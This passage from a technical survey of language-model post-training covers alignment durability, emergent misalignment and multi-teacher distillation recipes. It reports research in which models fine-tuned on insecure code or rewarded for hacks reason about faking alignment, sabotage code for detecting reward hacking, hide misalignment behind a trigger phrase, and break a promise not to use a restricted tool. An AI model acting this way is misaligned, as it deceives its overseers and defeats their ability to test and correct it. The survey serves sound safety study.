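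That is good evidence about style but weaker evidence about safety. The training set had only 13 examples of sensitive requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined what alignment changes by having an aligned Llama 2 model write responses and checking how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked about 78% of the tokens first and 92% in its top three. Most of the tokens that changed were stylistic, such as transitions and disclaimers. Counting tokens can understate a change, though, because a single "cannot" near the start of a response affects everything after it.

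*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated out the part of alignment that only affects the final choice of token. This part accounted for much of the improvement in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but less of the improvement on tasks that require reasoning. Putting this part back into a model whose alignment had been damaged restored much of the lost behaviour.

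Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have cited small datasets, small changes to the weights and clever prompts as if they were the same kind of evidence. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Alignment is superficial in this sense if that program is short once a pretrained model is available. This claim is clearer than the original, but it doesn't settle whether alignment survives later training, because a change that takes little information to make could still be easy or hard to remove.

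### Why refusals weaken

Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. The models then complied with harmful requests more often, although the effect was much smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

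Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a likely reason in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They measured the KL divergence between aligned models and their base models at each token of harmful text. The models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The SFT loss shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.01 but each later token a probability of 0.8, because refusals in its pretraining data continue in predictable ways. The opening contributes 4.6 to the loss and each later token only 0.22. Training can therefore produce reliable refusals mostly by changing how responses begin. Later fine-tuning on ordinary data works directly against that change, because nearly every response in that data begins by helping.

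Qi, Panda and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds training examples in which a response starts to go along with a harmful request and then stops and refuses, so that the model learns to refuse later in a response too. The other protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning by multiplying each token's SFT update by

weight = 2σ(−β × log-ratio)

The log-ratio compares the token's current probability with its probability in the aligned model. The weight starts at 1, as in ordinary SFT, and falls as the token becomes more probable. For a token that has become 2.7 times as probable, the weight is 0.24 with β = 2 and 0.95 with β = 0.1. The researchers used larger values of β for the first five tokens than for the rest, which limited how much the opening could change. Both remedies made refusals more durable with little loss of performance on the new task.

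These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that answered immediately. Newer models often reason before they answer, and whether they refuse may then depend more on that reasoning than on the opening words of the answer.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Under their assumptions, further training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

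One experiment trained models to write positive film reviews, then trained them on negative ones. Models that had seen a larger number of positive reviews lost this behaviour faster. The decline slowed as the models approached how they had behaved before either round of training, and the pattern was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

The slowdown fits the theory, but the fast start has a simpler explanation. Negative words are least probable under a model that has trained heavily on positive reviews, so SFT makes its largest updates on them. The later training in the experiment also directly opposed the earlier training, so the results don't show that a model drifts back when later training is unrelated.

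### Emergent misalignment

Later training can also make a model worse than its pretraining would suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw it didn't mention. The data contained nothing about ethics or the role of AI. Yet when people asked the model ordinary open-ended questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice.

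On eight questions the researchers chose, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect was broad, but most of the model's answers were still normal.

The team trained three other models as controls:

- One learned from secure code and stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't the cause.
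- One learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It showed almost no misalignment.
- One learned to accept harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions.

The second control is the most informative because it changed only the request and kept the assistant's code the same. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, and secretly giving a user flawed code suggests that the assistant is malicious.

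In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, the model almost never gave misaligned answers, so a developer who didn't know the phrase could easily conclude that the model was safe.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that internal features linked to morally dubious characters became more active after the narrow training. The misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of earlier alignment.

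They also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to zero. That is encouraging for a developer who notices the problem, but the score covers only the situations tested. The version with a hidden phrase would also have scored close to zero in a test without the phrase.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the effect is so uneven. They used the model's internal activations on each test question, recorded before the narrow training, to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The predictions worked to some extent even with activations from the pretrained model, so the outcome depends partly on tendencies that were in the model before its alignment training. They also tried different learning schedules to find a model that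 learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example.

### Safety training after reward hacking

A developer is unlikely to train a model on deliberately flawed code, but reinforcement learning can reward bad behaviour without anyone intending it. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass even though the program doesn't work.

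In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks through synthetic documents or prompts. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on other tests got worse at about the same time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in 50% of responses. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

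The team then applied ordinary RLHF safety training, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, where it used tools over many steps. Testing it only in conversation would have suggested that the safety training had succeeded.

Three changes did work. The first was to stop the model from learning the hacks, and the second was to use more varied situations in the safety training. The third was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. With this prompt, the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%.

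Inoculation prompting resembles the control with the computer security class, because changing the request changes what the same behaviour implies. It doesn't stop the cheating, so developers still need better tasks and checks. The team chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a normal training run. It does show that safety training can correct a model's behaviour in one setting and leave it misaligned in another.

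### Doing what the grader rewards

A model could also behave well because it has learned what its grader rewards. During training, it would look the same as a model that does what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs.

They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred, without showing any model acting on it, so the model couldn't simply imitate them. The measure of reward-seeking was

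rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

In both cases the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A model that follows users gets a negative score, one that follows the grader gets a positive score, and one that ignores both gets about zero.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. The scores changed much less when the documents set users against developers, or either against a fictional EU law, so the model was probably not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

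The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
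| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any of the documents. It could be honest, but mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Two checks support the method. Models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership each scored highest for the party they were trained to please. The gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version of it trained to reward-hack.

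The o3 result comes from one run, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication by a student on a training course, applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and found no such effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than o3's, and reward-seeking may require a more capable model or longer training. For now, reward-seeking is a demonstrated risk of reinforcement learning rather than a general result of it.

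If reward-seeking does develop, later safety training may not remove it. A reward-seeking model that gets a low score for dishonesty could become more honest in general or learn only that this grader checks for honesty, and either would raise its score. Tests of the finished model may also fail to distinguish between the two. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of samples from Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

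### How reinforcement learning spreads a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning, which before-and-after measurements don't explain. The framework, called trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning setups.

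A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a single score θ determines how often a model shows a trait, so that its rate is p = σ(θ), and that responses with the trait earn Δ more reward on average. Raising θ slightly increases p in proportion to p(1 − p), and increases the average reward by Δ times as much. One small step along the gradient therefore changes the rate by about

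learning rate × Δ × p²(1 − p)²

If two traits have the same reward advantage, one that appears in half of responses grows about 640 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. Real models are more complicated, and GRPO's scaling of rewards reduces the difference.

The research group Geodesic calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, and argues that researchers should study the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning the model's alignment after pretraining, mid-training and a first round of SFT. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some support for this from a large open-weight model. The SFT checkpoint helped to predict the model's later alignment behaviour, but reinforcement learning could still greatly change how common a behaviour was.

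Training on a wider variety of tasks can also favor general strategies over narrow tricks. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. About 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, while all 10,000 can reinforce a strategy that works on every kind, such as working out what the grader rewards. With 1,000 kinds of task and the same number of updates, only about 10 can reinforce the trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce the general strategy.

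The framework by van der Weij and colleagues predicts this effect when total computation is fixed. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough. This complicates the lesson from Anthropic's experiment, where more varied safety training helped. Varied training favours whatever behaviour earns reward across all the tasks, which could be honesty if the graders reliably reward honest work, or exploiting a blind spot if the graders share one.

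Some later training can be designed to strengthen alignment rather than erode it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits also improved its models' alignment on other tests.

### Alignment data before post-training

If the starting checkpoint matters this much, developers might benefit from starting alignment earlier. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer labelled each piece of pretraining text as good or bad, for instance by how toxic it was. The model learned to predict text given its label, and the researchers gave it the "good" label when they used it. They trained some models this way from the beginning and switched others from ordinary pretraining to the labelled text for the last half or last tenth of training.

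The models that saw labels from the beginning produced the least undesirable text. Since the method was the same, the difference came from when it started and how long it lasted. But the models were very small, and nobody trained them further for other skills on the scale of current post-training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests more directly whether an early effect lasts. The researchers varied how much text about AI behaviour was in the models' pretraining data, then gave all the models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the ordinary, unfiltered mixture. Post-training reduced misalignment in the most misaligned models but didn't remove the differences between the models.

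A model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one, though worse than the one trained on the positive text. The researchers suggest that a bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it. But some ways of adding such text made misalignment worse, even after post-training, so a developer can't predict the final effect just from whether the added text describes good or bad behaviour. It is also unclear whether a 25-point advantage would last through weeks of reinforcement learning like Beam's.

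Leaving material out of pretraining can have a more durable effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the material far better than models whose safeguards came from post-training. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, whereas these models had never learned it. But filtering can't teach a model honesty, and it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt.

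Early alignment data also makes it harder to say where post-training starts. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert says that mid-training now strongly overlaps with SFT, because both can include written-out reasoning. He doubts that developers still have a "true base model" with almost no such training. If mid-training also includes documents about how an AI should behave, the checkpoint called the base model has already had some alignment training. Researchers who use that checkpoint as a baseline would attribute the effects of this alignment training to pretraining.

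## How released models combine the stages

Controlled experiments usually change one stage of a small model's training, but developers of large models have to choose all the stages. Their technical reports show which combinations worked well enough to release. Until 2025, most published recipes trained one model through a series of stages. Many 2026 recipes instead train several copies of a model on different subjects and then merge them.

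### From three steps to repeated rounds

InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022 with SFT, a reward model and PPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how later developers kept this pattern but repeated or replaced some of its parts. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and with several rounds of reinforcement learning.

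Llama 3, from 2024, used no reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts. Meta ran six rounds of the same cycle:

1. Train a reward model on human preferences.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt and keep those the reward model scores highest.
3. Run SFT on the responses that remain.
4. Run DPO on preference pairs.

Each round of Llama 3's training used the best models from the previous round. The reward model only filtered the data, but filtering can help a lot. If one response in five is good and the reward model always scores good responses above bad ones, the best of ten responses will be good 89% of the time. Repeating the cycle also keeps the training text fairly close to what the current model would write. Llama 3 may therefore have had some benefits of on-policy training while using objectives that are usually off-policy.

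The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, also from 2024, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR once each, and its paper introduced the term RLVR. SFT provided general skills, DPO improved the quality of responses, and RLVR trained skills that a program could check. The developers held out some tests during development to see whether the gains carried over to tasks they hadn't tuned for. Olmo 3 later used the same order for a reasoning model.

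### Reinforcement learning between rounds of SFT

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. Its recipe alternated between two methods:

- SFT on a starting set of reasoning examples
- reinforcement learning on reasoning problems
- SFT on selected responses from the resulting model
- a final round of reinforcement learning

The two SFT stages use the same training objective for different purposes. The earlier stage makes useful reasoning common enough for reinforcement learning to reward. The later stage copies what was learned through reinforcement learning into a model that can then be trained on other things, a step Zhao and colleagues call consolidation.

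DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the base model, without SFT. According to Lambert and Timbers, R1-Zero was used to seed reasoning behaviour for the full R1 run. R1-Zero learned to reason, but in the card-game experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning without SFT failed because the checker could find no answers to reward.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes a later model, suggests a way to avoid that problem. Reinforcement learning began from a model with no previous training on written-out reasoning. For mathematics and science, a prompt told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm kept the problem only if between 1 and 12 of them succeeded. The team limited responses to 8,000 tokens at first and gradually raised the limit to 128,000.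 The prompt and the choice of problems did much of what SFT usually does before reinforcement learning.

Microsoft AI still used SFT to keep these runs going. When a run became unstable, the team used SFT to train a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on responses the model had written during training, then continued reinforcement learning from that copy. The team used the same procedure to transfer progress to a newer base model. It also let the team remove responses that exploited the reward.

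About a million responses were enough for the copy to match the original. Responses from several late checkpoints prepared the copy better for further reinforcement learning than responses from the last checkpoint alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Responses from very early checkpoints made the copy worse. The copy could also lose its ability to handle long texts, so the team mixed some mid-training data back in. These SFT stages exist largely for engineering reasons, and a more stable run would have needed fewer of them.

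Smaller models can often skip most of this process. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese explainer that compares several recipes, lists four post-training stages for Alibaba's Qwen3, along with distillation from strong models to weak ones. In the Qwen team's comparison described earlier, on-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a small model and used far less compute.

### Specialist teachers and one student

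DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, started to divide the work. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train six specialists, ran SFT on their outputs to make a single model, and then trained that model with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. A month later, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash merged its specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that works roughly as follows:

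1. SFT on millions of examples produces a general model.
2. Reinforcement learning trains separate specialists in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety.
3. The general model becomes the student and writes responses to prompts from all these areas.
4. The algorithm sends each response to the teacher for that area, and the student learns from that teacher's scores as in ordinary OPD.

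In the general pattern Lambert describes, all the teachers descend from one SFT model. This should help the student, which learns more easily from a teacher whose outputs resemble its own. The process is also less linear than the list suggests, since earlier specialist checkpoints generated the responses for MiMo's SFT stage.

Xiaomi's default method also keeps some reinforcement learning in the final stage. The advantage of each token is

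ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage from the reward

where α sets the weight of the reward. For "Canberra" in the earlier example, the first term is 0.98. If the whole response is correct and has a GRPO advantage of 1.73, then α = 0.1 raises the total to 1.15. The reward gives the student a way to improve on its teacher, whereas pure OPD would only bring the two closer together.

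The table shows half of the twelve tests in Xiaomi's comparison.

| Test | Student before MOPD | Best teacher | Student after MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools to help customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
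| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

MOPD reduced the trade-offs between skills but did not remove them. The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests, a strong result for one model that replaces several. But Xiaomi's claim that MOPD preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain goes too far. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to the best teacher. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before MOPD, and its score fell by almost four points.

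### More teachers and more rounds

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps most of the V3.2 recipe but replaces the final mixed reinforcement learning stage with OPD from more than ten teachers. Each teacher went through SFT and then GRPO in its own domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length penalties and limits, so that one final model could offer a fast mode and two slower ones.

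For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model, which was a separate step in InstructGPT. Instead, the language model being trained evaluates responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its evaluations and its answers.

The distillation loss is a weighted sum over the teachers:

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

DeepSeek matches each task with the relevant teacher. If one teacher uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and another in 20%, the student could learn to use them 90% of the time in the first teacher's subject and 20% in the second's. If both teachers scored every prompt with equal weight, the student that minimizes this loss would use bullet points 60% of the time on every kind of prompt. Conflicts can still arise when teachers are matched to tasks, because all the subjects share the student's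 weights.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so storing all the teachers' probabilities would take too much memory. Instead, the system stores the teacher's last internal vector at each position and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed. In the larger V4 model, this vector has 7,168 numbers, about one eighteenth of the vocabulary size.

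NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) introduces a 550-billion-parameter model trained with more than ten teachers. Training goes from SFT to RLVR on a mixture of tasks, and then to two rounds of MOPD. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, some teachers in the second round are new or updated and others return from the first. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, a news article, says that NVIDIA rebuilt the teachers from the improved student. A better student can thus be the starting point for better teachers, a cycle Xiaomi also proposes. A last stage improves the model's ability to predict several tokens at once, which makes it faster.

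DeepSeek removed mixed reinforcement learning from the end of its training recipe, while NVIDIA kept it as preparation for distillation. The models also differ in architecture and data, so neither choice shows that the other was wrong.

Other developers have adopted the pattern for narrower and broader models:

- The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes five specialists for different kinds of coding and related work.
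- Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had nine specialists divided by subject and reasoning effort, according to a set of research notes titled *Kimi K3*.
- *Micius-Flash* (2026), published in November, describes an engineering model with four teachers.

Micius-Flash uses forward KL, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi use reverse KL. The student still writes the text, and at each position the loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, treating all other tokens as a single group. This should raise the probability of good tokens the student rarely picks, which is difficult when the teacher scores only the student's choices. The developers agree on the general pattern, but *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that they still have to decide which teacher to use for a prompt,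 how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers conflict.

### Models without this final merge

Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, as a single model in successive stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by three stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, work with tools over many steps, and general conversation. In the reasoning stage, the developers mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools, and found stable gains in all four.

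Parts of the recipe address known weaknesses of SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT examples include mistakes, but the loss excludes the mistaken tokens, so the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. The conversation stage includes responses written by experts, because training only on model-written text tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

Training in sequence still damaged earlier skills, so GLM-5 ends with on-policy distillation (OPD), using checkpoints from its own earlier stages as the teachers. This final stage needs only one response per prompt, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage, because the training signal comes from the teacher's probabilities instead of from comparing responses. GLM-5 shows that developers don't have to train specialists in parallel, though it still relies on distillation at the end.

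Microsoft AI trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1: one for science and competitive programming, one for agentic work, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows how much of the merged data came from each area.

| Area | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic work | 11% | 9% |
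| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Reasoning examples are long, so another area can have a third of the examples but hardly any of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that balancing the number of examples was important, and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice.

A short reinforcement learning stage then improved the model's safety and style and reduced its refusals of harmless requests. The team had to keep some science and coding problems in this stage, because otherwise the model's performance on difficult reasoning, a skill from an earlier stage, slowly declined.

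*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained the model with text-only SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of MOPD in the model's recipe. If the notes on Kimi K3 are right, Moonshot AI changed its approach within about half a year.

### Reasons for splitting the work

Lambert and Timbers say MOPD spread because mixed reinforcement learning had become expensive and prone to conflicts, separate teams could build specialists at the same time, and researchers had learned how to make on-policy distillation work.

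Xiaomi stresses the conflicts, calling them a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes another worse. *Deep Dive into Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a set of reading notes, gives the related reason that mixing many tasks in one run weakens the learning signal for each. This is plausible, since a batch of fixed size has fewer examples of each task when it covers more tasks.

But the developers' own results don't show that training on one subject generally harms performance on others. GLM-5 improved in all four areas covered by its mixed reasoning stage. Microsoft AI found that adding science problems to agentic training made training more stable and improved tool use, while the agentic tasks didn't affect science performance. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved mathematics and general reasoning. Lambert recalls from work on Tülu 3 that RLVR could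 teach mathematics without harming performance elsewhere.

The clearer conflicts are between reasoning and the way a model talks to people. MAI-Thinking-1 slowly lost reasoning ability during safety and style training unless the team kept some reasoning problems in the mixture, and MiMo's creative writing got worse as its mathematics and coding improved. Mathematics and coding both reward careful work towards a correct result, but a good story or a tactful refusal needs something else, which may be why these skills are harder to combine.

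Reducing cost is another reason to divide the work, although the savings are easy to overstate. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips were used only to generate responses. In one of the company's production runs, the median response time was 2 minutes for a test of instruction following and 93 minutes for a software engineering task, according to figures that Lambert reproduces. By the time the longer response is finished, the model may have changed many times, so the training becomes less on-policy. Separate runs let developers choose settings that suit each kind of task.

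MOPD still requires reinforcement learning to train the teachers, but the later merge takes less compute, and a developer can improve one teacher without retraining the others. Whether MOPD reduces total compute depends on how often the developer can reuse the teachers.

Dividing work among teams may matter as much as either of these reasons. Microsoft AI says it trained separate specialists "to enable parallel development" and doesn't mention conflicts in that explanation. A mathematics team and a safety team can work on separate copies for weeks, each with its own data and tests, and they need to agree on a model only when the copies are merged. A large company might prefer to work this way even if the skills never conflicted.

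Developers can also train a model on subjects one after another. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade did this with reinforcement learning, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 added on-policy distillation from several domains. Lambert says that some of this work went into the main Nemotron models, but that the field has not accepted a purely sequential approach as the best one. He describes current industry practice as a mixture of sequences, splits and merges, with a "shocking" number of stages.

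### How much a recipe can prove

A successful model shows that its recipe can work, but not that every stage was necessary. DeepSeek-V4, for example, differs from V3.2 in its size, architecture and pretraining data as well as its post-training. If V4 does better on a test, comparing the two models doesn't show how much of the improvement came from OPD.

Merging methods are also hard to compare across companies. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 73.4 on SWE-Bench Verified after MOPD, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers merged specialists by SFT, scored 73.5. These similar scores are weak evidence of how the two methods compare, because Microsoft's model has about three times as many parameters and the companies used different training data and test settings.

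Xiaomi's comparison of the student before and after MOPD is more useful, since it isolates the effect of the last stage. It still doesn't show what the same student would have gained from SFT or mixed reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. DeepSeek says OPD avoids the losses that often come with mixed reinforcement learning, but it gives no measured comparison in its explanation of the method. Microsoft AI describes what happened when it changed parts of its recipe, though often without giving scores.

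The spread of MOPD is also weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Xiaomi and DeepSeek both cite the Thinking Machines Lab report on OPD, and later developers could read about both models, so the developers didn't all discover the method independently. Developers also have more reason to publish the recipe that produced a good model than the ones they abandoned.

Tests that leave out a stage give better evidence, but they are rare for large models. The Olmo 3 team compared RLVR with and without DPO beforehand, and Google DeepMind tested versions of Gemini that had only SFT after pretraining. These experiments cover particular stages and outcomes, so they don't test either model's full recipe.

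Even a fairly open release can omit details. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* includes code for much of the process, but NVIDIA says it doesn't fully reproduce the reinforcement learning stage. Closed developers disclose much less. Their system cards, which describe a new model's safety and abilities, mostly cover tests of the finished model. The GPT-4 report mentions RLHF but gives no detailed recipe.

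Research papers sometimes reveal parts of the process, but not enough for outsiders to reconstruct a released model's full sequence of training stages. Anthropic's study of reward hacking used coding tasks from the company's real training and a separate stage of RLHF, and OpenAI's work on reward-seeking used checkpoints from an o3 run without safety training. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use MOPD, but he gives no source and doesn't say how many teachers they had or what other training came before MOPD.
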